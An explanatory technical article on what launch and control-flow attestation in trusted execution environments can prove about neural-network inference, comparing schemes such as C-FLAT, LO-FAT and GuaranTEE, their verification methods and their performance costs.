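# What runtime attestation of trusted execution environments can establish about neural-network inference

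## What does an enclave prove about inference before it starts?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor's memory and execution that the hardware isolates from the operating system and the machine's owner. It lets someone run a program on another party's computer without trusting that party to leave the program alone. Engineers call the isolated program an enclave, or a confidential virtual machine when the hardware isolates a whole virtual machine with its own operating system.

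Cloud companies now use TEEs for neural-network inference, which means running a trained model on a new input, such as a user's question to a chatbot. Before sending the question, the user's software can ask for launch attestation, a hardware-signed report that identifies the code loaded at start-up. Runtime attestation is signed evidence about what happens after start-up, including the inference itself. One kind, control-flow attestation, records the path a program takes through its code so that someone else can check it against the paths the program allows. Whether this would add anything for a neural network depends first on how much launch attestation already establishes.

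### What the hardware isolates, and from whom

Encryption protects data on a disk or a network, but a program needs readable data while it runs. On an ordinary rented server, the host operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) and any administrator can read that data in memory. In a trusted execution environment (TEE), according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, the processor encrypts the workload's memory with keys that never leave the chip, so a memory dump taken from outside contains only ciphertext.

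Cohere, which supplies language models to businesses, offers an attested service. Its *Security Model* places the inference server, and the prompts and responses being processed there, inside the service's boundary. The host operating system, the hypervisor, the load balancer, the network and Cohere's own staff are outside. The operator can still stop or restart the machine, and an observer can still see when requests arrive and how large they are. Attacks on the chip itself also remain possible.

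The main products differ in how much they isolate. Intel SGX isolates part of an application, and the untrusted remainder calls into the enclave and handles its input and output. Intel TDX isolates whole virtual machines and relies on an SGX enclave for their remote attestation, according to *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023). AMD SEV-SNP also encrypts whole virtual machines, and it keeps a table of each memory page's owner to prevent replay attacks. Arm TrustZone, found in phones and embedded devices, divides the processor into a normal world and a secure one. Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) hosts virtual machines in isolated "Realms", though no production cloud offered it in early 2026, according to *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026). In Keystone, an open-source TEE for RISC-V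 processors, a small trusted program called the security monitor sets which regions of memory all other software may access, as Pott, Wilke and colleagues describe in *HPCCFA* (2026).

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), so isolating the CPU alone would leave prompts and weights exposed in GPU memory. NVIDIA's H100 GPU has a confidential-computing mode to protect them. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents a design for attested language-model serving on commercially available hardware, explains that in this mode the confidential virtual machine and the GPU set up a secure session and encrypt the data that crosses the bus between them.

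### Launch attestation, step by step

Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis explain in *InferONNX* that loading an SGX enclave begins with the ECREATE instruction, which sets up the enclave's control structure. Further instructions, such as EADD and EINIT, prepare its memory and measurement before the processor can enter and run it. A confidential virtual machine loads much more: firmware, an operating-system kernel, configuration, and the inference software.

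During loading the platform computes the measurement, a cryptographic hash of the code and data. A hash is a number of fixed length that anyone can compute from a file. Changing one bit of the file gives a different hash, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly construct a second file that has the same one. Where there are several components, a TEE typically chains their hashes. If c₁, c₂, … are the components in order of loading and H is the hash function, a typical chain is

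m₀ = 0, mₖ = H(mₖ₋₁ ‖ H(cₖ)),

where ‖ means writing one string after the other. The last value depends on every component and on the order in which they arrived.

On request, the processor puts the measurement into a report and signs it with a key that chains back to the chip's manufacturer. The host never holds that key, so it cannot forge a report, but it could replay an old one. To prevent this, the verifier (the party that judges the evidence) first sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before, and the signature must also cover the nonce.

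The verifier then checks three things, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026): that the signature is valid under the manufacturer's certificates, that the measurement equals a reference value the verifier trusts, and that the nonce is the fresh one. Somebody has to supply the reference value, and it is useful only to a verifier who knows what software it represents. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the company publishes its expected measurements as signed releases and makes its builds reproducible, so that an outsider can compile the source code and get the same measurements.

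Someone other than the user can verify the evidence. For Cohere's deployments on AMD hardware, a proxy program on the customer's machine appraises the CPU evidence and uses an NVIDIA service to check the GPU. For deployments on Intel hardware, an Intel service appraises the evidence and issues a signed token that is valid for a few minutes, and the proxy checks that token. The customer's machine does less work in the Intel arrangement, but the customer depends on Intel's service as well as its chip.

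The three checks establish that a genuine enclave with the right code exists, but not that the user is connected to it. A dishonest host could pass on a real report from a real enclave and give the user its own encryption key. To prevent this, the report includes a data field that the code inside the TEE can fill. At start-up, that code generates a pair of keys, keeps the private key in protected memory, and puts the public key in the field, where the hardware's signature covers it. The user encrypts the prompt to that public key, so the host cannot read it. *OpenPcc* does the same with a single token that covers both the CPU and the GPU.

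The field could also carry a hash of an input, an output or an execution trace. But the hardware signs whatever bytes the enclave supplies and cannot check whether they are accurate, so the field's contents are only as reliable as the code that wrote them.

### Inference as a program

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula whose constants, the weights, come from training. A typical layer takes a list of numbers x and computes each of its outputs as a weighted sum:

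yᵢ = bᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ.

The layer then usually applies a simple function to each result, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. In code, the sum is a pair of nested loops. The outer loop goes through the outputs i and the inner loop goes through the inputs j, doing one multiplication and one addition on each pass. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs about 16.8 million multiplications, and a language model runs many such layers for every word or word fragment it produces. Loops like these take up most of the running time.

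The inference engine, the program that executes a model, is code, while the weights and the user's input are data. InferONNX, which runs inside SGX, keeps the two clearly separate. It uses ONNX, a standard file format that represents a model as a graph whose nodes are operations and whose edges are the data passing between them. The engine reads the graph and, for each node, calls a prewritten function for that type of operation. Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis chose this engine partly because it takes up only about 46 megabytes. An enclave under the first version of SGX has at most 128 megabytes, and PyTorch, the usual framework, takes up about 760.

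The image that starts the enclave does not include the models. A model provider uploads a model to the running server, which encrypts it and stores it on disk. When a client requests that model by its identifier, the server loads the file into the enclave, decrypts it and runs it, in several pieces if the whole model would not fit. So the launch measurement is the same regardless of which model the enclave later runs and whether its weights are correct.

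Commercial designs also require attestation before the weights are decrypted, but for a different reason. The weights are valuable, and their owner wants to know what will receive them before releasing them. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a scheme in which the enclave obtains the decryption key only after attestation succeeds, and decrypts the weights only inside protected memory. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* likewise describes an authority that releases model keys only to workloads with valid attestation evidence. The report used to justify releasing the weights is therefore produced before the enclave can read them.

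A measurement can still cover the model. An engine can hash the weights as it loads them and report the result, though the reported hash is unreliable if the engine is. A compiler such as TVM can also turn a model into an executable, which a launch measurement can cover like any other code. Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis decided against compiling because a model provider whom the user does not trust could hide malicious instructions in the compiled program. A fixed engine that only interprets a model file gives such a provider much less room to do this, but the measurement then identifies the engine and not the model.

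### What can go wrong after the report

Identifying the engine is not enough, because the engine may not always do what its source code appears to do. *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified* (2022) describes attestation as guaranteeing that the code is genuine, but genuine code can contain bugs. Much low-level software is written in C or C++, which let a program write past the end of the memory set aside for a piece of data. Suppose a server copies each incoming request into a 1,000-byte space without checking its length. A 1,100-byte request overwrites the next 100 bytes of memory. A stranger can send that request after the enclave has produced a valid report, and it changes none of the program's instructions.

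Asking for a new report does not help much, because the launch measurement in it is still a hash of what the machine loaded when it started. That hash is the same before and after the oversized request. Cohere's proxy sends a new nonce each time it fetches a key from an AMD deployment. The company describes the result as reflecting the environment's current state, but the nonce shows only that the report is new.

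Engineers can make such bugs rarer. InferONNX builds on Tract, an engine written in Rust, a programming language that rules out most errors of this type. But it also links in MbedTLS, an encryption library written in C that handles data from the network.

What an attacker can do with a memory bug falls into two classes, and one small program shows both. Morbitzer, Kopf and Zieris (2022), in *GuaranTEE*, divide a password check into five basic blocks, which are runs of instructions with one entry and one exit:

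- N1 reads the user's input.
- N2 compares it with the stored password.
- N3 fetches private data, if the two match.
- N4 fetches public data, if they do not.
- N5 returns what the program fetched.

The program permits five jumps: N1 to N2, N2 to N3, N2 to N4, N3 to N5 and N4 to N5. The blocks and permitted jumps form the program's control-flow graph. Suppose N4 has a bug that lets an attacker write to memory.

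Control-flow hijacking makes the program jump where its author never intended. When a program calls a function, it stores the address to return to afterwards. The attacker enters a wrong password, reaches N4, and uses the bug to replace the stored return address with the address of N3. The program then fetches the private data and returns it, even though the graph has no jump from N4 to N3. Attackers can also chain many short fragments of existing code, called gadgets, to perform whatever computation they want. Defences that block foreign code do not stop this, because the attackers add no code of their own.

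A data-only attack changes values in memory while using only permitted jumps. Here the attacker enters a wrong password, reaches N4, and uses the bug to overwrite the stored password with "hello". The program then continues to N5 and returns public data. When the attacker next enters "hello", the comparison in N2 succeeds and the program runs through N1, N2, N3 and N5, as it would for an honest user. Ammar, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes (2024), in *SoK*, their survey of runtime defences, distinguish simple changes to a variable, like this one, from attacks that corrupt a series of conditions and loop counters to build a longer computation out of permitted jumps.

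The distinction matters a great deal for inference, because models differ almost entirely in their data. An attacker who can write to an engine's memory can change what the model computes by overwriting some weights, without redirecting any jumps.

### The several meanings of "runtime attestation"

Researchers use quite different kinds of evidence to cover what happens after an enclave launches, and often call them all "runtime attestation". *ReCFA* (2021) defines the term broadly, as measuring the states of a running program and the properties of its inputs, outputs and behaviour. The password check helps to distinguish these kinds of evidence.

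The most direct way to extend launch attestation is to hash the program's code again while it runs. This detects instructions modified since start-up, unless the attacker restores the original code before the hash is taken, which is known as the time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In the password check no instruction changes, so a second measurement would match the first after either attack. The hash is still necessary because, as *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) points out, two executions can follow the same path and behave differently if their instructions differ. A record of the path therefore means little unless the verifier also knows what code was on it.

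Logs of loaded components record what a machine started and in what order. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture keeps such a log for user programs. TDX has runtime measurement registers that hold chained hashes like those shown above, and Chutes, an AI inference provider, documents using them during boot. A log like this can show that somebody started an unapproved program inside a confidential virtual machine. However, it would contain only one entry for the password check, and that entry would be the same whether or not the check ran correctly. Ammar and colleagues therefore classify the Linux system as load-time attestation, separate from runtime methods.

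Control-flow attestation records the program's jumps. The prover, which runs the program, sends the record to the verifier, who compares it with the control-flow graph. The verifier would find the jump from N4 to N3, but the visitor who typed "hello" would look like any other user with the right password. A related defence, control-flow integrity, checks jumps on the machine itself and typically halts the program at a bad one, but it gives a remote party no evidence of what happened.

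Data-flow attestation is meant to cover that case. *On the Verification of Control Flow Attestation Evidence* (Caulfield and Rattanavipanon, 2024) describes it as having the prover report the execution's data inputs as well as its path. The evidence would then include the oversized entry that overwrote the password, and a verifier who worked through the program with the same inputs could discover that "hello" should have failed. This takes more work than looking up jumps in a graph, and the evidence grows with the data.

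Proof of execution is narrower. It is signed evidence that a named operation ran to completion and produced the reported output, and it does not necessarily record the path taken through the code. Other methods record neither paths nor inputs. Pott and colleagues mention one that lets an inspector examine an SGX enclave's memory without breaking the enclave's protection.

### Attested inference services in 2026

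Several companies now use launch attestation in commercial inference services. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, on its own chips, for requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (June 2026) announced the system's extension to Google Cloud, using Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode and Google's Titan security chip. Google has a separate service for its Gemini models. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the servers that receive requests run in confidential virtual machines on AMD hardware, while the models run on Google's own accelerators, with platform protections Google calls comparable to those of a typical TEE. Cohere sells attested inference to businesses on AMD or Intel processors with NVIDIA GPUs. Microsoft lists confidential inference with the speech-recognition model Whisper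 on Azure.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed documentation dated 22 May 2026 for the ordinary programming interfaces of the largest providers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock) and found none that offered callers attested inference. Google and Amazon both rent out suitable hardware, and Ansari attributes the absence to product decisions, since the technology exists. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes only a design for such a service.

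The services also differ in how far outsiders can use the evidence. In its first release, Google published hashes of its binaries and planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence later. *OpenPcc* reports that outsiders can use Apple's published software images to confirm what is running, but can't rebuild the software because too little of the source and build process is public. It also criticizes Apple's original design because Apple both runs the service and makes the chip that attests to it. On Google Cloud, Apple now requires at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for components that could leak user data.

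Smaller providers have had cruder problems. An independent audit, *Is private inference real yet?*, recorded that on 5 May 2026 one group of models at the provider RedPill was running on development images that allowed the operator to log in remotely. The setting was in the measured start-up script, so the attestation was accurate. But someone would have had to read the script to notice the setting, rather than just compare the script's hash with the expected one.

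Apple and Google both plan for an attacker who gets in after launch. Google's document lists flaws in application code as a threat, and Google relies on separate virtual machines to contain a compromise. On Google Cloud, Apple first parses each request's network data in a dedicated process, replaces the shared inference software after a short lifetime, and keeps the attested keys in another confidential virtual machine that takes no outside input. These measures limit what an intruder can reach and for how long. Neither company's document mentions recording the inference software's execution path, so a client whose request reached compromised software would have the same valid attestation report as every other client.

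## How does control-flow attestation decide that an execution matches?

Control-flow attestation would give such a client a second piece of evidence, a signed record of the path the software took while handling the request. Someone then has to decide whether that path was valid. *C-FLAT* (Abera, Asokan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method for small embedded devices and tested it on the controller of a syringe pump, which dispenses measured doses of fluid. The controller's program has about 13,000 instructions, far fewer than an inference engine, but later schemes follow much the same procedure.

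### From the challenge to the verdict

The verifier does much of its work before the program runs. It builds the control-flow graph from the program's binary by finding the basic blocks and the jumps that can connect them. In the design by Abera and colleagues, it then computes the record that each possible path would leave and stores these records in a database. It has to do this only once for each version of the program.

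Each attestation then takes four steps:

1. The verifier sends a challenge, which names the part of the program to run and includes a fresh nonce.
2. The prover runs that part of the program, while a trusted recorder notes every jump.
3. When the program finishes, the recorder signs the record together with the challenge, using a key that no other software on the device can read.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the record with the ones it computed beforehand.

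The recorder needs protection from the program it monitors, because an attacker who hijacked the program could otherwise erase the record. C-FLAT's recorder runs in the secure world of Arm TrustZone, and the pump's program runs in the normal world. Abera and colleagues rewrote the program's binary so that before each jump, control passes to the recorder, which receives the jump's source and destination addresses. An ordinary measurement of the code must accompany the record to show that the prover is running this rewritten program.

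### One hash for a whole path

The most obvious record is a list of all the jumps. Abera and colleagues rejected it because jumps are so frequent that a small device would soon run out of space. Their recorder keeps a running hash instead, built in the same way as the chained launch measurement. If b₁, b₂, … are the blocks in the order in which they run, then

h(0) = 0, h(i) = H(h(i − 1), bᵢ).

The final value has the same length however long the program runs.

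The password check from the *GuaranTEE* example has only two permitted paths, one for a correct password and one for an incorrect one, so the database holds two hashes. Hijacking the return address in N4 produces a third hash, which the verifier rejects. The "hello" attack produces the same hash as an honest login, so the verifier accepts it.

Each two-way branch in a row doubles the number of possible paths, so a program with 20 of them has 2²⁰ paths, or about a million, and one with 100 has about 10³⁰. Researchers call this path explosion. It makes the database impossible to fill, and because hash functions can't be run backwards, a verifier without the database can only guess at paths until one fits. Lengert, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes (2026) report in *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* that, for this reason, most recent schemes have gone back to sending the whole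 log.

### Loops

Loops greatly increase the number of valid hashes, because every additional pass changes the running hash. If a loop makes 512 passes and contains one two-way branch, the program can go either way on each pass, so this loop alone has 2⁵¹² valid sequences.

Abera and colleagues treat a loop as a small program of its own. The recorder saves the main hash when the program enters the loop, starts a new hash for each pass, and counts how many passes produced each value. When the loop ends, it resumes the main hash and adds the loop's hashes and counts to the report. For the loop with one branch, the report contains at most two hashes, with counts that add up to 512. This reduces the number of possible results from 2⁵¹² to 513. The report doesn't include the order of the passes, so a run that alternated between the two routes produces the same report as one that took the first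 route 256 times and then the second 256 times.

The report also becomes longer, because it needs an entry for every distinct route through every loop. The longest report for the syringe pump was 1,527 bytes.

On the pump, the loop counts were the most informative part of the evidence. The final hash was the same whatever the dose, because the dose only determines how many times one loop runs. Abera and colleagues then attacked their own device by overwriting the variable that holds the dose. Every jump was still permitted and the hash was normal, but the loop count showed how much fluid the pump had dispensed. A verifier who knew how much the user had ordered could detect the mismatch.

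*LO-FAT* (Dessouky, Zeitouni and colleagues, 2017) moved the recorder into hardware. It added circuits that monitor every instruction as a small RISC-V processor executes it, so the program runs unmodified and at full speed. The circuits increased the processor's logic by about 20%.

Without a rewritten program to mark the loops, the hardware has to detect them itself. It treats any backward jump as a loop unless the instruction also saves a return address, as a function call does. It records each route through the loop as a string of bits that show which branches the program took. The first time the program takes a route, the hardware hashes its jumps. After that, it only adds one to a counter. The signed report contains the hash, the routes in order of first occurrence, and the number of passes for each. The prototype by Dessouky and colleagues can follow up to 16 branches on one route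 and loops nested three deep, and the simplest way of multiplying two matrices already uses all three levels.

### Graph check and path check

A verifier with a record in hand can apply either of two tests. A graph check asks whether the control-flow graph permits every recorded jump. A path check asks whether the whole record equals one expected path, including the number of passes through each loop. A dot product of two lists of numbers, which is the weighted sum in the inner loop of a neural-network layer, shows how far apart they are. A simple version has four blocks:

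- A sets the sum and the position to zero.
- B compares the position with the length n, and leaves the loop if the position has reached it.
- C multiplies one pair of entries, adds the product to the sum and moves on to the next position.
- D returns the sum.

The graph permits four jumps: A to B, B to C, C to B and B to D. With n = 512, a correct run executes C 512 times and makes 1,026 jumps. Suppose an attacker uses a memory bug to change n to 256. The program then executes C 256 times, makes 514 jumps and returns the sum of only the first half of the products. If every product were 1, it would return 256 instead of 512.

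A graph check looks up the truncated run's 514 jumps and finds all of them in the graph. The graph permits the jump from B to D whether it comes after 512 passes, 256 or none, so the check accepts the run. A path check that requires 512 executions of C rejects it because C executed only 256 times.

Pott and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own scheme, which uses a graph check. The check accepts any number of passes through a loop, even if the source code fixes the number at 16, because the graph does not record it. The exception is a loop that the compiler has fully unrolled, writing out the passes one after another. A dot product unrolled this way is a single run of instructions with no exit halfway. But compilers often unroll a loop only partly. If each pass handled eight entries, a correct run would make 64 passes, and a graph check would still accept 32.

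To check the path, the verifier must know to expect a count of 512. In the syringe pump, the expected count came from the user's order. An inference engine that interprets model files reads n from the file, so the verifier has to work out the count from the model and can't get it from the engine's code alone. The record must also contain the count. *LightFAt* (Gonzalez-Gomez, Nassar and colleagues, 2024) points out that some schemes avoid path explosion by treating a whole loop as one block. With that kind of evidence, a verifier couldn't detect the truncation even if it knew the right count.

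Passing a graph check is evidence that nobody made the program jump where its author never intended. Passing a path check adds evidence that the program went the way the verifier expected for this input at every branch, though neither check covers the numbers being multiplied.

C-FLAT's comparison with a database of all valid paths falls between the two. It identifies the path the program took, but it is a path check only if the verifier knows which path to expect. In another attack on the syringe pump, Abera and colleagues altered the table that the program uses to interpret its keypad, so that it registered a key press and moved the syringe when nobody had touched a key. The loop count showed which key the program had registered, but to recognize the attack, the verifier also had to know that nobody had pressed that key. In Dessouky and colleagues' LO-FAT protocol, the verifier chooses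 the program's input and sends it with the challenge, so it can check whether the path is valid for that input. Other inputs, which the verifier did not choose, may still reach the program while it runs.

A verifier can make a graph check stricter without requiring one exact path. If two places in a program call the same function, a plain graph contains a jump from the end of the function back to each of them. An attacker could then enter the function from the first place and return to the second, using only jumps in the graph. Abera and colleagues prevent this by numbering each call and its matching return. A verifier with a full log can also prevent it by keeping a shadow stack, a separate list of the addresses the program should return to. Ammar and colleagues call such tests path-sensitive, because the jumps they permit depend on the path the program has taken so far. The truncated dot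 product would still pass these tests, because its loop contains no calls or returns.

### Where the graph comes from

All of this assumes the verifier has the right graph. Most jumps are easy to map because the instruction contains the destination. But an indirect jump takes its destination from memory or a register while the program runs. C programs make indirect jumps when they call a function through a pointer, and an inference engine that looks up a function for each operation in a model may well do the same.

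Static analysis tries to work out all possible destinations from the code without running it. Pott and colleagues used Ghidra, a tool for analysing binaries, and found that it did not reliably detect all the destinations. For a test program with calls through pointers, they wrote a compiler plug-in to predict the missing destinations, which they then added to the graph. The plug-in requires the source code. Chilese, Mitev and colleagues (2024) write in *One for All and All for One* that a graph is certain to be complete only if the program has no indirect jumps. They cite a finding that earlier methods of approximating the graph missed 34.9% of basic blocks on average.

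The alternative is to run the program on many inputs and record the paths it takes. The C-FLAT prototype obtained its valid measurements this way, and Abera and colleagues report that this method quickly found the valid paths of the syringe pump. With a larger program, the runs will probably miss some valid paths.

The verifier raises a false alarm when an honest run makes a jump that is missing from the graph. If the graph includes a jump that the program should never make, an attacker can use it unnoticed. When analysts can't determine where an indirect jump may lead, they often permit many destinations, which reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. Ammar and colleagues describe such over-approximated graphs as common in control-flow integrity too, because constructing exact graphs for complex programs remains an open problem.

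Chilese and colleagues argue that schemes like C-FLAT and LO-FAT also miss every attack in the parts of a program that the graph leaves out. This seems too strong. A verifier that rejects all unknown jumps would reject an attack there too, though it could not distinguish the attack from an honest run through the same code. The claim does hold if the analysis that missed part of the program also decided where to insert calls to the recorder, because jumps in that part then leave no record. Dessouky and colleagues make this criticism of C-FLAT, and their hardware avoids the problem because it records every jump, whether or not anyone has analysed the code.

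### What the verifier can learn from each kind of evidence

Schemes that send the full log can shorten it in several ways without losing information. If an instruction fixes the destination of a branch, one bit is enough to record whether the program took it. The log can record a simple loop as an address and the number of passes, which is 512 for the dot product. *Efficient Control Flow Attestation by Speculating on Control Flow Path Representations* (2025) describes SpecCFA, in which the verifier predicts which stretches of path will occur often and assigns each a short symbol. The prover writes the symbol in place of the stretch, and the verifier can always translate it back.

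In *ENOLA* (2025), the prover reports how many times each block ran, along with hashes of the path. The verifier then searches the control-flow graph for a path that fits, following permitted jumps, subtracting each visited block from the counts, and backtracking when it gets stuck. In the worst case, the search time grows exponentially with the number of blocks, though the counts and hashes usually rule out most wrong paths early.

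Caulfield and Rattanavipanon compared the types of evidence by what a verifier can do after an attack. With only a hash, the verifier can tell that the path was invalid but not what the path was. To recover the path, it would have to try invalid paths until one produced the same hash, and there are far too many to try. With a full log, the verifier follows the program through the graph, keeping a shadow stack, and finds the exact call or return that went wrong and where it led.

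Some schemes mix the two, logging calls and other forward jumps in full but combining all returns into one hash. If that hash is wrong, the verifier knows an attacker changed some return address but not which one. The rest of the log is then of little use, since the program could have gone anywhere after the bad return.

A full log can even help locate the bug. SABRE, a tool by Caulfield and Rattanavipanon, does this without source code for programs on two families of small processors. In one of their examples, the 8th log entry is the call that began a function, and the 17th is that function's return to the wrong address, so something must have overwritten the return address in between. SABRE steps through the instructions between the two entries, using symbols for unknown values, until it finds the one that overwrote the address. If the program had already released that memory, SABRE classifies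 the bug as a use-after-free. If the write happened repeatedly in a loop, SABRE assumes that data ran past the end of its buffer, as with the 1,100-byte request, and generates a patch that checks the bounds.

A hash would be enough for a user who only wants to know whether to accept a model's answer, provided the verifier can compute the expected value. A log matters more to the operator, who has to find and repair the fault.

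The verifier must also receive the log, which a compromised device can withhold. If it does, the verifier will distrust the device but have no information about the attack. Lengert and colleagues work on a stricter version, control-flow auditing, in which trusted hardware on the device sends the log. Earlier designs paused the program after each part of the log until the verifier had approved that part. Lengert and colleagues' design divides the log's memory into two slices, so the program can fill one while the verifier examines the other, and it waits only if both are full.

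### When a match is a statistical judgement

Some researchers avoid needing a complete graph by training a model to recognize normal executions. Chilese and colleagues use a small neural network with 8,128 parameters. They record one normal run as a sequence of blocks and turn the sequence into a graph. For each block, they note features such as how often it ran and when it first and last appeared. The network learns to represent each block as a short list of numbers, so a whole run becomes a set of points.

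The verifier converts a new run in the same way. It finds the distance from each point in the new cloud to the nearest point in the reference cloud, and takes the largest of these distances. The run matches if this distance is below a threshold, which Chilese and colleagues calculate from ten other normal runs as the mean distance plus two standard deviations. A match shows that the run was about as close to the reference as normal runs usually are, but not that every jump was permitted.

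They tested the method on 18 small benchmark programs and on the encryption library OpenSSL, whose traces ran to millions of steps. On the benchmarks, the average F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were real, was 98.03% for control-flow hijacking and 91.01% for data-only attacks, and 3.19% of normal runs set off false alarms. On OpenSSL, the scores fell to 97.49% and 84.42%, and the false-alarm rate rose to 5.47%.

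The results varied widely between programs. On a program that counts prime numbers, the method caught only 53% of the data-only attacks. On the benchmark closest to a neural network, which multiplies matrices of whole numbers, the method caught about 97% of both kinds of attack and raised false alarms on 0.28% of normal runs. The normal runs of this benchmark differed by only a few steps in about 420,000, which probably made deviations easy to see.

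But Chilese and colleagues made most of their attack traces artificially, by inserting extra steps into normal traces. For the data-only attacks, they inserted about 2,000 steps in repeated blocks. The truncated dot product has missing steps instead, and these results do not show whether the method would detect them.

Gonzalez-Gomez and colleagues measure how many instructions the processor completes per cycle and how often it uses its cache, averaged over 300 milliseconds, instead of recording any jumps. A classifier trained only on normal runs decides whether the two averages are unusual. They tested it on one purpose-built program with a deliberate bug, which they ran 1,500 times normally and 1,500 times under attack. The classifier missed 1.18% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 5.61% of the normal runs.

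Error rates like these would be a serious problem for a busy inference service. With a false-positive rate of 3.19%, a service that handled a million honest requests a day would reject about 32,000 of them. If real attacks were rare, nearly every rejection would be a false alarm, and the operator would need other evidence to identify the real attacks.

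## Can a trace be recorded inside an enclave, and at what cost?

C-FLAT protects its recorder from a hijacked program by running only the recorder in TrustZone's secure world and leaving the program in the normal world. *TRACES* (2024) uses a similar layout for embedded devices and keeps its log in protected memory. This layout would not work for confidential inference. The inference engine has to run inside the enclave, because the normal world does not protect a program from the operating system, and the host could read the prompts and weights there.

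The recorder could run inside the enclave too, but it would then share memory with the engine, and a bug like the 1,100-byte request could let an attacker overwrite both. A recorder outside the enclave can't observe what happens inside. *Designing a Provenance Analysis for SGX Enclaves* (2022) points out that SGX even blocks Processor Trace and Last Branch Record, Intel processor features that log a program's jumps. Its system, SgxMonitor, therefore adds recording code to the enclave and sends the trace out through a protocol designed to withstand a hostile operating system.

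### A recorder inside the enclave

GuaranTEE, by Morbitzer and colleagues, also records the trace from inside an enclave. It runs the program and the recorder in one SGX enclave and the verifier in another, so an attacker who takes over the program can't change the verdict directly. The attacker can still try to change the evidence on its way to the verifier, and most of the design is meant to prevent this.

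An extended compiler inserts a call to the recorder at the start and end of every basic block. Each call passes a numeric ID unique to its place in the program. Addresses would not work as IDs because the program loads at a different random address each time. Before a return or another indirect jump, the inserted code also combines the ID with the distance to the destination, so changing the destination changes the record. This exposes jumps into library code, which may contain no calls to the recorder.

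The compiler places these calls as close to the jump as it can. In the password check, an attacker who has replaced the return address in N4 gains control only when N4 returns, and the recorder logs the wrong destination just before that. The record then stays in the enclave's memory with thousands of others until it is sent. During that time, the attacker controls the program and wants to delete the record.

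A running hash prevents this. It works like C-FLAT's, except that it starts from a secret that both enclaves share. The recorder deletes the secret after computing the first hash, and it overwrites the old hash each time it adds an ID. When it has collected 10,000 IDs, it sends them with the current hash, and the verifier recomputes the hash to check that it matches. To remove the bad jump from the list, an attacker needs a hash that matches the shortened list. Computing one requires the hash from before the bad jump, which the recorder has already overwritten.

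This argument fails if the attacker copied the hash earlier. Morbitzer and colleagues assume that a malicious client can gain full control of the program's data memory through a bug. It seems such a client could read the running hash just before the bad jump, save it, and later rebuild the chain from that point without the jump. *ENOLA*, which is for microcontrollers, has a defence that would help here. It keeps its running hashes in two processor registers reserved by the compiler, where a bug that only reads and writes memory can't reach them.

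The batches travel through ordinary memory that the host can read and alter. Several measures protect them there:

- The recorder encrypts each batch in a way that reveals any alteration.
- It derives a fresh key for every batch from the previous key, using a function that nobody can run backwards, and deletes the old key. An attacker who takes over the program gets the current key but can't decrypt earlier batches, which contain earlier hashes.
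- Both enclaves count the batches. If the host removes one, the counts no longer match and the next decryption fails.
- The verifier acknowledges the batches at regular intervals, every ten by default. If no acknowledgement arrives, the program stops, so the host can't simply switch the verifier off.

After a successful attack, the attacker has the current key and hash and could send normal-looking batches from then on. The verifier must therefore catch the first bad jump. It looks for this jump by checking the trace against a graph that it learned by running the service on test requests. An attack that joins the first half of one valid path to the second half of another would pass this check.

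The service's owner can read the results through an encrypted connection, after using launch attestation to confirm that the verifier is genuine. Clients take no part and receive no evidence. Morbitzer and colleagues excluded them because they treat clients as possible attackers and wanted to leave the service's interface unchanged. A chatbot user would have to rely on the owner to read the log and act on it.

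### The cost of recording every block

Morbitzer and colleagues measured the overhead of recording on a rented Microsoft Azure machine. They ran ten small benchmarks in SGX with and without the recorder, so the difference excludes the overhead of the enclave itself. They also tested a more realistic program, a service that signs health certificates such as proofs of vaccination.

| Program | Without recording | With recording | Slowdown |
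|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 192.77 iterations/s | 1.00 iterations/s | 192-fold |
| Solving linear equations | 4,302.4 iterations/s | 23.5 iterations/s | 182-fold |
| Assignment problem | 121.51 iterations/s | 0.17 iterations/s | 713-fold |
| Fourier series | 62,574 iterations/s | 11,438 iterations/s | 4-fold in the published table |
| Signing service | 54.79 µs per request | 57.28 µs per request | about 5% |

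The average slowdown across the ten benchmarks was 225-fold. Morbitzer and colleagues attribute the difference from the signing service to the benchmarks' very high processor load, since an ordinary service spends part of its time waiting for the network or the operating system. Based on their other measurements, the slowdown also seems to depend on the amount of work between records.

The signing service makes about 539 records per request, or one every 101 nanoseconds. The extra 2.49 microseconds per request comes to about 4.6 nanoseconds per record. The queue between the enclaves takes about 38 nanoseconds to move each record, so it keeps up. The inner loop of a neural network produces records much faster. In *NeuralNetTest*, a Java version of the same benchmark, each pass does just one multiplication and one addition, which takes roughly a nanosecond on a modern processor. If each pass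 makes two to four records, the queue takes roughly 75 to 150 nanoseconds to move them, and the program has to wait. By this rough estimate, the wait would account for much of the 192-fold slowdown.

The same explanation fits the Fourier benchmark, which spends most of its time in library functions that compute sines, cosines and powers. The extended compiler probably did not insert calls into those functions. An inference engine that calls a ready-made library for its matrix multiplications might also run at close to full speed, but the trace would then record only the call to the library and its return, leaving out most of the computation.

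The signing service's overhead is low only because the recorder sends records in large batches. When it sent each record separately and waited for an acknowledgement, a request took 755.84 microseconds, nearly 14 times as long as without recording. But large batches delay detection. A batch of 10,000 holds the records of about 18 requests, so the service may have answered many clients before the verifier detects a bad jump. The owner of a signing service can then revoke the certificates and replace the key, but the owner of an inference service cannot undo the leak of a prompt or the model's weights.

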